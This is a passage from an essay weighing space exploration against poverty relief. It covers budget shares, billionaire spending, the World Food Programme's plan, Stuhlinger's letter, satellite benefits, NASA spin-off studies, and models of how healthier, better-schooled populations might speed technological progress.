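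The reply does damage the idea that released money would reach the poor. If 99.5% of the budget goes elsewhere and people are still hungry, NASA can hardly be the reason, and a Congress that wanted to feed them could have found the money already. A rough sum shows how much this matters. The United States gave $29.0 billion in foreign aid in 2025, about 0.4% of federal spending. If Congress cut $1 billion from NASA and spread it across the rest of the budget in the usual proportions, aid would receive about $4 million. Even at GiveWell's prices that would save some 800 lives instead of 200,000. In general:

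lives saved = money released × share that reaches the best programmes ÷ cost per life

History since Apollo suggests that little of the money spent on space would otherwise go to the poor, though nobody has measured how much. Critics of space spending usually assume that all of it would, while defenders assume that almost none would.

None of this affects whether a dollar does more good spent on space or on poverty. In *The social critics' reply* (2010), Munévar gives the critics' answer that the sums are large even when the shares are small. The proposed price of the Hubble telescope was about $1.5 billion, which would not solve the world's problems but could do a lot of good. Foreign aid is also a tiny share of the American budget, but that doesn't mean it can't matter.

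India's first Mars mission, which reached the planet in September 2014, cost about $74 million, remarkably little for a flight to another planet. The economist Jean Drèze had called it part of the Indian elite's delusional quest for superpower status, and other campaigners asked how a country with so many malnourished children could afford it. In 2013, the year of the launch, India's parliament passed a law entitling about two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain, at roughly $20 billion a year. The mission's entire budget would have covered less than a day and a half of that, so it is hard to believe that it left the food programme short of money. Yet at GiveWell's figure of $5,000 a life, $74 million could have saved nearly 15,000 lives. About 1.3 million Indian children were dying before the age of five each year, many from causes that a clinic could have treated cheaply. India's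 health services may not have been as efficient as GiveWell's figure implies, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the money could have saved about 1,500 children.

Some British politicians and newspapers also objected to sending aid to a country with a space programme. They worried that money is fungible. If Britain pays for a school that India would have built anyway, India can spend the money it saves on rockets. The reasoning is sound in that case, but where a state is too poor or too indifferent to build the school itself, the aid adds a school that would not otherwise exist.

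A government may defend its spending on space by saying that it would not have given the money to the poor anyway. Philosophers have argued over a similar case since 1986, when Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate. He is the best person to review a new book, but if he agrees to do it he will never write the review. Some think he should refuse, given what he would actually do. Others think he should accept, because he could write it if he chose to. A campaigner deciding whether to lobby against NASA is right to ask what Congress would do with the savings, since she does not control that decision. But Congress does, so if it spends a billion dollars on a lander and excuses itself by saying that it would otherwise have cut taxes, it is treating its own choice as something outside its control.

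### Private fortunes

Much of what Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, spend on space is their own money, so no parliament decides how to divide it. *The Case for Space Billionaires*, published in the American magazine *Reason*, argues that if voters may put billions in taxes into space, rich people may put in their own money. That is a fair answer to anyone who says they have no right to. But Singer's argument was about what people ought to do with money that is rightfully theirs, so it applies most strongly to billionaires. Private and public spending are also hard to separate, because NASA is a large customer of both men's rocket companies.

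Musk has said that more than 99% of the economy should go to solving problems on Earth, and perhaps 1% or less to extending life beyond it. One percent of world output is a little over $1 trillion a year, nearly eight times what governments now spend on space and more than three times what Sahoo and colleagues estimated it would cost to cut extreme poverty to 1% at the old poverty line. Bezos has called his critics "mostly right" but says people have to work on both Earth's problems and space.

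A tax on such fortunes would turn private money into public revenue. In October 2021 Democrats in Congress proposed one that would have cost Musk about $50 billion. *Elon Musk vows to sell $6 billion in Tesla stock* (Barrett, 2021) reports his argument that the money would do more good on his mission to Mars. Reason doubts that the government would have used it any better. As in the calculation for the federal budget, perhaps half a cent of each dollar would have gone to foreign aid without a law earmarking the revenue.

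The same month, a public request came close to testing whether Musk would give money to the hungry. David Beasley, the head of the United Nations' World Food Programme, congratulated Musk on Twitter for reportedly making $36 billion in a day, and added that a sixth of that would save 42 million people close to famine. Musk answered that he would sell Tesla shares at once if the agency could describe exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger. Michigan Public's *How $6 billion from Elon Musk could feed millions on the brink* (2021) reports that Beasley quickly explained he had meant feeding people on the brink of starvation. World Food Program USA, the agency's American partner, acknowledges this limit in the title of an appeal, *$6.6 Billion Dollars Won't End World Hunger*.

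In November the agency published the plan that Musk had asked for. World Food Programme's *WFP's plan to support 42 million people on the brink of famine* set out one meal a day for a year, at 43 cents a meal, in 43 countries. The total was $6.6 billion:

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Food and its delivery | $3.5 billion |
| Cash and food vouchers | $2.0 billion |
| Running the work in each country | $0.7 billion |
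| Global management and oversight | $0.4 billion |

That is about $157 per person. If the plan had saved 42 million lives, it would have been some thirty times cheaper than GiveWell's best programmes, which is hard to believe. As with nets, most of the recipients would probably have survived without the help. All but 584,000 of them were in the second-worst category of hunger, where many are in grave danger but most would survive the year. The plan was still good, and much more specific than Musk's challenge required, but it could not end hunger because the same people would need to eat the following year.

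Musk gave away $5.7 billion in Tesla shares that November without saying who received them. Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, found that they went to his own foundation, which gave about $160 million to charities that year. The shares therefore went to neither the hungry nor a rocket programme, though Reason had counted them as evidence of his generosity. The foundation now holds about $16 billion. According to Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*, it gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, of which more than $310 million went to another Musk nonprofit that runs a school in Texas. A Memphis group that evaluates anti-poverty programmes received $5.9 million.

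The World Food Programme got its money from governments instead. It raised $14.2 billion in 2022, more than double its 2017 total, and Beasley praised the United States and Germany for giving more, Fortune (2023) reported. He expected to raise less than 40% of the $23 billion needed for 2023. In 2025 both countries were among those that cut aid most.

Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation from The Economist, says that Musk led the demolition of the American aid agency and that he regards his companies, including SpaceX, as his real contribution to humanity. American aid fell by more than $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, at least 75 times what his foundation gave away. Many other people were involved in the cuts, and keeping the agency open would not have required SpaceX to build fewer rockets.

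## Can expanding into space itself reduce poverty?

Some supporters of space programmes think we don't have to choose between exploring space and helping the poor, because they expect space exploration to make poor people better off. The best-known version of this argument is a letter by Ernst Stuhlinger, a senior NASA scientist who was studying how to send people to Mars. Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, had asked him how he could propose spending billions of dollars on this while children were starving. In *Why Explore Space?*, Stuhlinger (1970) replied that in the long run the journey would do more to reduce hunger than many of the aid projects then being debated.

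### The count and the lens-maker

Stuhlinger told her a "supposedly true" story about a count who lived in a small German town about 400 years earlier and gave a large part of his income to the poor. The count met a man who spent his evenings grinding lenses and looking through them at tiny creatures, and took him into his castle to do this full time. The town was suffering from plague, and its people were angry that the count was paying for what they considered a useless hobby. The count told them that he gave them as much as he could afford but would also support the lens-maker. The work led to the microscope, and Stuhlinger concluded that the count had relieved far more suffering this way than he would have by giving the town everything he could spare.

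The microscope did transform medicine, but it came too late for the town. Plague had largely disappeared from western Europe by the 1720s, and nobody identified the bacterium that causes it until 1894. The story also leaves out patrons who funded less fruitful work, such as alchemy. Still, the story gives a good reason to fund some research with no obvious use, even in an emergency. That reason applies equally to mathematics or the study of beetles, so Stuhlinger needed another argument for going to Mars.

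He argued that satellites would help farmers and that inventions made for spacecraft would spread to ordinary industry. He admitted that getting food to hungry people was mostly a political problem, but he hoped that space would make nations friendlier. A month earlier, while the damaged Apollo 13 was returning to Earth, the Soviet Union had stopped its own broadcasts on the frequencies the spacecraft was using. Americans and Russians have since shared a space station for more than 25 years. Their cooperation in orbit did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, though they continued to work together there afterward.

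### What satellites do for poor people

Stuhlinger was right about satellites. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite, which photographed farmland and forests, two years after his letter. Weather satellites have also improved greatly since then.

Bangladesh is the usual example of the lives weather satellites save. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, count 500,000 deaths in the 1970 cyclone and 4,234 in the 2007 one. The World Bank gives lower tolls, 300,000 and 3,500, in *Climate finance protects the vulnerable* (2020), and says the two storms were similar in strength. In 1970 satellite pictures could take 23 hours to reach the country, according to The New Humanitarian's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths*.

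But much else changed over the same years. Bangladesh had 44 cyclone shelters in 1970 and now has more than 14,000, along with 76,000 volunteers who warn people door to door with flags and megaphones. In 1991, satellites could already track a storm across the Bay of Bengal, but the shelters had room for only a tenth of the people on the coast, and about 140,000 people died. Myanmar had several days' warning of Cyclone Nargis in 2008, but as Haque and colleagues describe, officials passed it on badly and had published nothing about shelters. More than 140,000 people died. Satellites can give people time to escape, but people also need to hear the warning and have somewhere to go.

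Trials give cleaner evidence about farming. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 250 villages in Telangana, a southern Indian state where farmers depend on the monsoon. The researchers randomly assigned villages to receive a forecast, about 40 days ahead, of when the rains would start, an offer of insurance against late rain, or neither. Farmers who had expected the rains earlier than the forecast date planted 22% less land than similar farmers without a forecast, and those who had expected them later planted 21% more. Food consumption per person rose by 7%. Farm profits did not clearly rise for any group, and they fell by about 40% among the farmers who had planted less, partly because those farmers did more work off the farm. Floods that July also make the profit figures hard to interpret. The trial covered only one season, and the gain in food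 consumption was barely statistically significant, but a forecast costs very little to send.

Satellites account for only part of a gain like this. Rethink Priorities' *Better weather forecasting* explains that forecasters combine satellite observations with others from the ground, and that they need data from the whole globe to forecast more than four or five days ahead.

Herders in northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia can buy insurance that pays out when satellite images show unusually sparse vegetation. Insuring them would be very hard without satellites, because someone would have to travel around counting dead cattle. In *Long-run Effects of Catastrophic Drought Insurance*, Barrett, Jensen and colleagues (2024) used randomly distributed discount coupons to estimate the insurance's effects over ten years. The share of household members who had completed the schooling expected for their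 age was 28% in insured households and 12% in the others. Insured families had moved from goats, which children often herd, to camels and cattle, which children rarely herd, so boys had more time for school. The insurance did not clearly raise income or wealth.

*Cash transfers and index insurance* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2017) compared satellite-based insurance with a cash programme for the same Kenyan herders. The two did about equally well per dollar of total cost, but the insurance did considerably more with each extra dollar, since most of its cost was in setting it up. This is good evidence that a satellite service can compete with giving people cash, at least once the satellite is in orbit.

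For weather forecasting, poor countries now mostly lack equipment on the ground. According to *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, a seven-day forecast in a rich country is on average more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor one. This is partly because the weather in some regions is harder to predict, but poor countries also have fewer weather stations and launch fewer weather balloons. The World Meteorological Organization's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts* reports that, in experiments the organization commissioned, basic observations from under-resourced countries made forecasts significantly better. The next million dollars for improving African farmers' forecasts should probably go to weather stations.

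Satellite communications help ships and remote villages, but they probably have a smaller effect on poverty because most phone calls and internet traffic travel through towers and cables on the ground.

These satellites give little support to the case for settling space, because they carry no crew. The United States launched its first weather satellite in April 1960, more than a year before President Kennedy proposed going to the Moon. Human spaceflight did contribute in one case, when photographs that astronauts took in the 1960s helped persuade American officials that Landsat was worth building, but a camera could have taken them without a crew.

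A better argument for a link is that people who want to settle space have made satellites cheaper to launch. Musk founded SpaceX to get people to Mars, and its reusable rockets have cut launch prices sharply. Most of the company's early income came from NASA and satellite owners, who would have paid for cheap launches whatever Musk's goal was. But older rocket companies had the same customers for decades and did not build reusable boosters, so his goal may well have mattered. Even so, a government that wants cheaper launches can pay for those without paying for a settlement.

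### Spin-offs and growth

Stuhlinger claimed that about a thousand innovations a year passed from the space programme into ordinary technology, and that the innovations from a Mars project alone would be worth many times its cost. Economists have since tried to measure how much Apollo helped the wider economy.

Researchers can't measure the effect of NASA contracts by checking whether places that had them grew faster, because NASA chose firms that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway. To avoid this problem, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) uses declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology from the years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. These reports show what getting into space required, independently of NASA's choices. Kantor and Whalley then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the industries in each county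 that were already working on such technology, and compared manufacturing there with manufacturing elsewhere from 1947 to 1992.

The industries that had started early received more NASA money, and their jobs, output and capital grew by 35 to 50% relative to others. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and firms became bigger without becoming noticeably more productive. Each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents. Government spending in general typically raises it by 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. New technology can take decades to spread, but the effects were not much bigger by the early 1990s, Whalley says in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the research.

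The figure of 30 cents may not be exact. Kantor and Whalley's (2023) draft of *Moonshot* put it at $1.60, which they considered similar to the effect of ordinary government spending. In both versions, they found no sign that NASA's technology made neighbouring firms more productive. They studied only manufacturing in large urban counties, and they warned that their method could miss benefits to other sectors, the work of universities and NASA's own laboratories, and technology that spread abroad, which is the part that matters for someone in Zambia.

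Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025), in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They traced 71 million citations among 7.5 million American patents to see how far later inventions drew on space technology, directly or through other patents, and used the results in a model of the American economy. In the model, a dollar spent on space in the 1960s eventually added $2.20 to output if later gains count for less than early ones, and $6.00 if they count equally. From the 1980s onwards, the same increase in space production raised long-run output by only about half as much as before.

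The lower estimate is more believable. A citation links a later invention to an earlier one, but the later one might have appeared anyway. Corrado and colleagues assume that these links raise productivity, whereas Kantor and Whalley looked for higher productivity near NASA's contractors and did not find it. The industry code that Corrado and colleagues use for space also covers ordinary aircraft. By their measure, space patents peaked as a share of the total in the spring of 1960. Patents usually take years to be approved, so most of those inventions probably date from before NASA opened in October 1958 and may reflect work on jet aircraft and missiles more than the effort to reach the Moon.

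### Why not buy the benefits directly?

Even if spin-offs were large, a government that wanted better heart monitors could fund their development directly. Stuhlinger expected Sister Mary Jucunda to raise this objection, and he answered that people often make more progress by aiming at a very hard goal, which inspires them and leads to other work. Brookings' *Industrial policy for the final frontier* similarly argues that the extreme constraints of space force engineers to innovate and that its risks attract entrepreneurs.

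Computer chips are probably the best example of a useful technology that space spending helped to develop. In the early 1960s the Apollo guidance computer used a large share of all the chips made in the United States, at a time when few other customers could afford them, and these orders helped manufacturers learn to make chips cheaply and reliably. The American air force helped in the same way by buying chips for nuclear missiles, so although the chip makers needed a rich customer that cared a great deal about reliability, it did not have to be a space agency.

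Supporters of space settlement argue that it would produce inventions especially useful to the poor. Skran (2016), in *Settling Space Is the Only Sustainable Reason*, points out that settlers would have to grow food in little space with little water, recycle all their waste and treat illness far from any hospital. Skran is an officer of the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement. Remote medicine could help in places with few doctors, and farming with little water could help in dry ones. But a greenhouse designed for the Moon would solve many expensive problems that a farmer in Malawi does not have, since she already has air, soil and sunlight.

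Research aimed directly at poverty had major successes in the Apollo years. Plant breeders, funded by American foundations, developed short wheat and rice plants that greatly increased harvests in Asia. Doctors in Dhaka and Calcutta showed that a drink of water, sugar and salt could keep cholera patients alive, a treatment that has since saved tens of millions of people, most of them children. These projects cost a tiny fraction of what Apollo did. But they are famous successes, and listing only them leaves out the research that failed, just as Stuhlinger's story leaves out the alchemists. A fair comparison would need the average return to poor people from each kind of research, which nobody seems to have calculated. Still, there is no good evidence that space research is a cheaper way to reduce poverty.

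Kantor attributes Apollo's weak effect on the rest of the economy to its engineers mostly combining and speeding up existing ideas, while basic science might have spread more widely. Whalley thinks people should judge a space mission by how much they value completing it. That is a reasonable way to defend a Moon landing, but it means no longer defending it as a good way to help the poor.

### Solar power, asteroids and a trillion people

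Satellites and spin-offs don't require anyone to live in space, but the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed a scheme in which settlers would benefit people on Earth. In 1969 he asked his students at Princeton whether a planet's surface was the best place for a growing industrial civilisation, and decided that it was not. Simberg's *The Return of the Space Visionaries* describes the plan in O'Neill's book *The High Frontier* (1977). Thousands of people would live in large spinning habitats built from lunar material. They would also build huge arrays to collect sunlight, and cover their costs by beaming the power to Earth as microwaves.

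O'Neill wanted to put solar panels in a high orbit, where they would get sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds and hardly any night. He wanted to build with lunar rock because lifting a kilogram away from the Moon takes only about a twentieth of the energy needed to lift it away from Earth. But he asked for large investments before anyone could know whether the scheme worked, and Senator William Proxmire refused to give a penny to what he called a "nutty fantasy".

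Solar satellites now have a harder time competing, because solar panels on the ground cost less than a hundredth of what they did in 1977. In 2024 NASA estimated that electricity from solar satellites in 2050 would cost 12 to 80 times as much as renewable electricity made on Earth, though it could become competitive if launch and manufacturing costs fell far enough. Even then, robots might build the satellites, and nobody would need to settle space to run them. Poor villages would still need a grid to carry the power from the receiving station, and lacking one is a large part of why many of them have no electricity now.

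Asteroids contain enormous amounts of metal, but nobody has mined any for sale. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost more than $1 billion and brought back about 122 grams of an asteroid in 2023. A mine would be far more efficient than a scientific mission, but its cost per gram would have to be millions of times lower to compete with most mines on Earth. Large imports would also push down the price of the metal. Cheaper platinum would help car makers, but it would do little for people in extreme poverty, who spend most of their money on food. Skran expects great wealth from asteroids but concedes that Mars is unlikely to have much to export for the time being. So far, people have mostly bought satellite navigation from space.

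Jeff Bezos, like O'Neill, envisions people living across the solar system, in his case a trillion of them, or about 120 times today's population. Even if the population grew by 1% a year, faster than it is growing now, it would take about 480 years to get there. A civilisation of that size might be extremely rich, and its scientists might make discoveries that benefit everyone, but the people who live on $3.00 a day now would benefit only if the plan produced something useful within their lifetimes.

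### Robots and universal high income

Musk now says that robots and artificial intelligence will end poverty. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, he said they could bring abundance and a "universal high income". Sina's *马斯克再画饼！比起末日 AI、机器人更可能带来全民高收入* (2026) reported this under a headline accusing him of making more empty promises. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, reports his forecast that a billion humanoid robots will produce more than all of humanity within a decade. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, notes that Musk also complains about governments giving things away and recently implied that free bread helped bring down ancient Rome.

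His evidence is mainly his own forecast of what Tesla's robots will be able to do. Even if he is right, higher output would not be enough. The world can already afford to end most extreme poverty, but governments have not paid for it. Robots could lower the cost further, but someone would still have to decide to pay. If robots did end poverty, they would do it from factories on Earth, without anyone having to go to Mars first.

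## Would ending poverty first speed up later expansion?

Stuhlinger told Sister Mary Jucunda that a journey to Mars would help feed the hungry. Some people argue the reverse, that ending poverty first might get us to Mars sooner. If poor children survive, eat well and go to school, some of them will become engineers and many more will pay taxes. If this argument is right, people who care mainly about expanding into space also have a reason to help the poor.

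Greaves and Tarsney (2023) come close to arguing that ending poverty first would speed up later expansion. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, they discuss longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's important choices. They suggest that the best longtermist reason to speed up economic growth may be that growth would speed up space settlement. Whether settling space sooner would be good is a separate question.

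Ending poverty first would speed up later expansion, the argument goes, because fewer children would die, and those who lived would be healthier and stay at school longer. Some of them would become scientists and engineers, whose discoveries would make spaceflight cheaper and safer. Meanwhile the economy would grow, so governments could afford larger projects.

Keeping children alive is the most important step for them but does the least for science. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that the world has fewer than ten million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. If all 4.9 million children who died in 2024 had lived and gone into research at that rate, there would be 5,000 to 10,000 more researchers. Preventing every child death for forty years would increase the world's number of researchers by perhaps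 2 to 4%. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to live.

Ending extreme poverty would add little to the world economy. If all 811 million extremely poor people had $3.00 a day, their combined income would be about $890 billion a year, roughly half of 1% of world output. Countries can afford large space programmes when their incomes rise well past the poverty line. So the argument that ending poverty first would speed up expansion depends mostly on how many more people would get the schooling to become researchers, and how much technology they would add.

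### How more researchers become better technology

Economists often describe research with a simple equation:

new ideas per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers and A is the existing level of technology. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the number of new ideas grows as more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they have only about 1.4 times as many, because laboratories duplicate one another's work.

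The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is above zero, they help, as better microscopes help biologists. If φ is below zero, they make the next discovery harder, because researchers have already found the easy things. At zero the two effects cancel out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of technology:

growth rate = θ × L^λ × A^(φ − 1)

When φ is less than 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth as A rises. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, the number of researchers has to keep growing too. In the long run the two are linked by

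A is proportional to L^(λ ÷ (1 − φ))

American data give a rough estimate of the exponent. The number of researchers has risen enormously since the 1930s, but productivity has grown no faster than before. Jones finds that this fits a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, which makes the exponent about 1/3. The level of technology then rises with roughly the cube root of the number of researchers.

If better health and schooling gave the world 20% more researchers, technology would end up about 6% more advanced, since the cube root of 1.2 is about 1.063. If technology normally improves by 1% a year, that is a lead of about six years. Growth would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate, so the lead would last but stop widening.

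The lead would also take time to build up. With the same numbers, the equation gives half of the 6% gain after about 22 years. If researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, so that λ is 0.5, a φ of −0.5 fits the same American data. The final gain is still 6%, but the first half takes about 45 years.

No one has measured how many researchers the end of extreme poverty would produce. A generous guess is about 1.1 million, an increase of 11%. This assumes that extremely poor families now produce no researchers, and that after poverty ends their children take up research as often as everyone else does now. Jones considers a much larger change, in which China, India and other countries develop fully and the number of researchers rises threefold or sevenfold.

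| Change | Long-run gain in technology | Lead at 1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11% more researchers (extreme poverty ends) | 3.5% | 3 to 4 years |
| 20% more researchers | 6% | 6 years |
| Three times as many | 44% | 37 years |
| Seven times as many | 91% | 65 years |

How much ending poverty would speed up expansion therefore depends on what counts as ending it. Raising everyone above $3.00 a day might bring later projects forward by a few years at best, because a child whose family lives on $3.10 a day would still be unlikely to become a physicist. Giving everyone the schooling and opportunities available in rich countries might bring those projects forward by decades, but it would cost far more and take far longer.

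Falling birth rates could make talent in poor countries more important. Women in most rich countries, and in China, now have too few children to keep the population steady without immigration. Jones shows that if the number of researchers keeps shrinking, technology eventually stops improving. If φ is −2 and technology starts out growing 1% a year, a 1% yearly fall in researchers would leave it stuck at about 1.6 times its present level. Sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the world's extremely poor people live, is the main region whose population is still growing fast. A civilisation trying to reach other stars may need researchers from there just to keep its technology improving.

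### How reliable is the cube root?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and finds that research is getting less productive in nearly all of them. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The exponent differs a lot between fields, though. The estimates Jones draws from this work imply that 20% more researchers in a field would eventually make chips about two and a half times as dense but raise corn and soybean yields by only about 3%. The cube root fits the whole American economy and is close to the average of the fields studied. But nobody seems to have estimated the exponent for rockets or sealed habitats, so spaceflight could be closer to chips or to corn.

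Even the overall figure is uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that researchers often don't know whose work to count. Progress in chess programs, for example, may depend on a few people who write the best program, on everyone who works on games, or on faster computers. When they fitted the equation to data, counting researchers often did not improve the fit. People still had to make the discoveries, but the records are too short and noisy to show how much one more researcher adds.

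Other economists doubt this interpretation. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that productivity may have slowed because good ideas have become harder to sell. If so, 20% more researchers might discover more than the cube root implies, but the world would benefit only if firms used the discoveries. Six years is a rough estimate, and three or twelve would not be surprising.

### Children who could have been inventors

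The strongest evidence for the argument is about talented people who never get to use their talent. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records to tax returns to trace the childhoods of 1.2 million American inventors. Children whose parents were in the richest 1% were ten times as likely to become inventors as children whose parents were in the poorer half.

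Differences in ability could explain part of the gap, so Bell and colleagues looked at the school records of 2.5 million children in New York City. Maths scores at age eight or nine explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Scores at thirteen or fourteen explained half, which suggests that poorer children fall behind while they are at school. Even among children with the highest maths scores, those from poorer families were much less likely to become inventors.

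Children's surroundings also mattered. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent computing inventions, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Children of people who had patented amplifiers tended to patent amplifiers rather than antennas. Genes could hardly explain such a narrow match, so Bell and colleagues conclude that growing up near inventors makes a child more likely to become one. Moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise her chance of becoming an inventor by at least 17%, and perhaps by as much as 50%.

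"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" estimates that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented as often as white men from well-off families. Inventors from the underrepresented groups are cited about as often as others, so the missing inventors, whom the paper calls "lost Einsteins", would probably have been just as good.

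This is stronger evidence that the world wastes talent than that ending extreme poverty would recover it. Children from the poorer half of American families rarely become inventors, even though their families are rich by world standards. Girls from rich families also face a barrier unrelated to money. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, according to figures Jones cites. Cash payments can keep children in school without giving them any contact with engineers.

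Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, looked at poor countries directly. They followed 4,710 teenagers who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for each country's best school mathematicians. Everyone in a given year faces the same problems, so the scores can be used to compare a teenager from Vietnam with one from France. The scores predicted later success well. Gold medallists who went on to earn doctorates in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as people with doctorates from the ten best departments.

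Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. If contestants from all the poorer countries had done as well as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations.

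Agarwal and Gaule could not tell why the gap exists. Poorer countries have weaker universities, and gifted graduates who must support their parents may choose a job at a bank over a doctorate. Some of the people who did not become mathematicians may have done equally useful work elsewhere, though Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that these people had moved into other sciences or visible jobs in industry. If more of them had become mathematicians, they might have taken university posts that others would have filled, as Soviet mathematicians did when they arrived in America in the 1990s.

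The 10% figure is probably too low for the world as a whole, because it leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals. When the study came out, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team. Children there with a talent for mathematics may never discover it.

### Do healthier children earn more?

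A few studies have followed poor children into adulthood. The best known began in 1998, when the economists Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel helped arrange deworming treatment at 75 primary schools in western Kenya. The schools joined in stages, in an order unrelated to how well the schools were doing, so pupils at some received two or three more years of pills than pupils at others. Twenty years later, those who had received more were earning about 13% more per hour and spending about 14% more. They also worked less in farming and were more likely to live in a city. The pills cost less than a dollar a year per child.

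The deworming result is hard to interpret, because reviews of many other trials have found little effect on children's weight or school performance. The gains were also mostly among men. GiveWell removed deworming charities from its top list in 2022 because it was less sure of them than of malaria nets and vaccines.

A trial in Guatemala had a similar result. From 1969, researchers gave a nutritious drink to small children in two villages and a much less nutritious one to children in two others. Men who had received the better drink before they turned three later earned 46% more per hour. The gain did not appear among women, and with only four villages, something else about one of them might have caused the men's gain.

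The benefits of helping adults do not always last as long. In 2008 the government of Uganda offered groups of young people about $400 per person to learn a trade and buy tools. Four years later they earned 38% more than similar people who had received nothing, but after nine years the others had caught up. The grants may still have been well worth giving, because they made people less poor for several years. But they are much weaker support for the claim that reducing poverty now would improve technology in the 2070s.

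In Kenya and Ethiopia, children of herders insured through the program that used satellite images were far more likely to have completed their schooling on time than children in uninsured households. Help in childhood seems to have lasting effects, and the argument that ending poverty would speed up expansion depends on such effects. These studies show that healthier children can become more productive adults, but none counted how many became scientists, and they don't show that these adults would design better rockets.

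### Do healthier countries grow faster?

Studies of whole countries should show whether these gains add up, but economists have argued about this for almost twenty years. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, studied the years after 1940, when new medicines and public health campaigns spread around the world. In some poor countries, life expectancy rose from about 40 to more than 60 within a few decades.

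They could not simply compare health with income, since richer countries can buy better health. Instead, they calculated how many deaths in each of 47 countries in 1940 were due to 15 diseases that medicine was about to bring under control. Countries with more of these deaths had more to gain from discoveries made elsewhere, regardless of how well their own economies were doing.

Life expectancy rose faster in those countries, but income per person did not. Each 1% increase in life expectancy raised the population by 1.7 to 2%, while total output grew much less. The extra people had to share the same land and only slightly more machinery.

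*Disease and Development Revisited* (Bloom, Canning and Fink, 2013) argued that this comparison was misleading. There is an almost perfect correlation between how much disease countries had in 1940 and how much life expectancy they gained afterwards. The slow growth of the countries that gained the most might therefore result from their poor health in 1940, when many of their future workers were sick children. A child who escaped malaria in 1950 would not have made a factory more productive until about 1970.

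When David Bloom and colleagues included each country's life expectancy in 1940 in the calculation, better health went together with faster growth. But the measure that Acemoglu and Johnson had used to isolate the effect of medicine no longer worked, because it now predicted almost nothing. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates do not prove that health causes growth. One estimate implies that an extra year of life expectancy raises income by up to 15% over sixty years, which looks too high, and they suspected that education or social conditions account for part of it.

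In their reply, *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) replaced life expectancy in 1940 with life expectancy in 1900, which overlaps less with their measure. They also tried a different statistical method, and then assumed that early health has benefits as large as studies of individuals suggest. They still found no sign that longer lives had raised income per person over 40 or 60 years.

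The figure taken from studies of individuals is probably the best guide to the size of the effect. Raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 would increase income per person by about 15% after sixty years, or about a quarter of 1% a year. That gain is useful but far too small to turn a poor country into one that pays for Moon bases. Better health alone seems to increase a country's population for a few decades before it makes the country much richer. A larger population helps in the research equation, where L is the number of people, but only if the extra people get enough schooling to become researchers.

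### China

China is the obvious example of a country that escaped poverty and then became a space power. In 1981 nearly nine in ten Chinese people were extremely poor by the World Bank's line of the time, and now hardly any are. China has landed probes on Mars and on the far side of the Moon, and runs its own space station. Its government spends roughly $20 billion a year on space, more than any other government except that of the United States. The country's spending on research of every kind rose from about 0.6% of GDP in the mid-1990s to more than 2.6%.

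The effect on world research was also large. Jones finds that growth in the number of researchers in OECD countries slowed from 4.1% a year before 2003 to 2.8% afterwards, but the slowdown almost disappears when he adds China and Russia.

China's history also fits the idea that health and schooling come before growth. Life expectancy rose from the low 40s around 1950 to the mid-60s by 1980, despite a terrible famine, and most children learned to read. Yet the country was still very poor when its leaders began to open up the economy in 1978. Healthy, literate workers may have made the later boom possible, but they were not enough to start it.

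China worked on reducing poverty and developing its space programme at the same time. It launched its first satellite in 1970, when almost everyone in the country was poor. Its leaders approved a programme to send people into orbit in 1992, when more than half of the population was still in extreme poverty. Nobody can say how the space programme would have gone if the government had waited until poverty ended.

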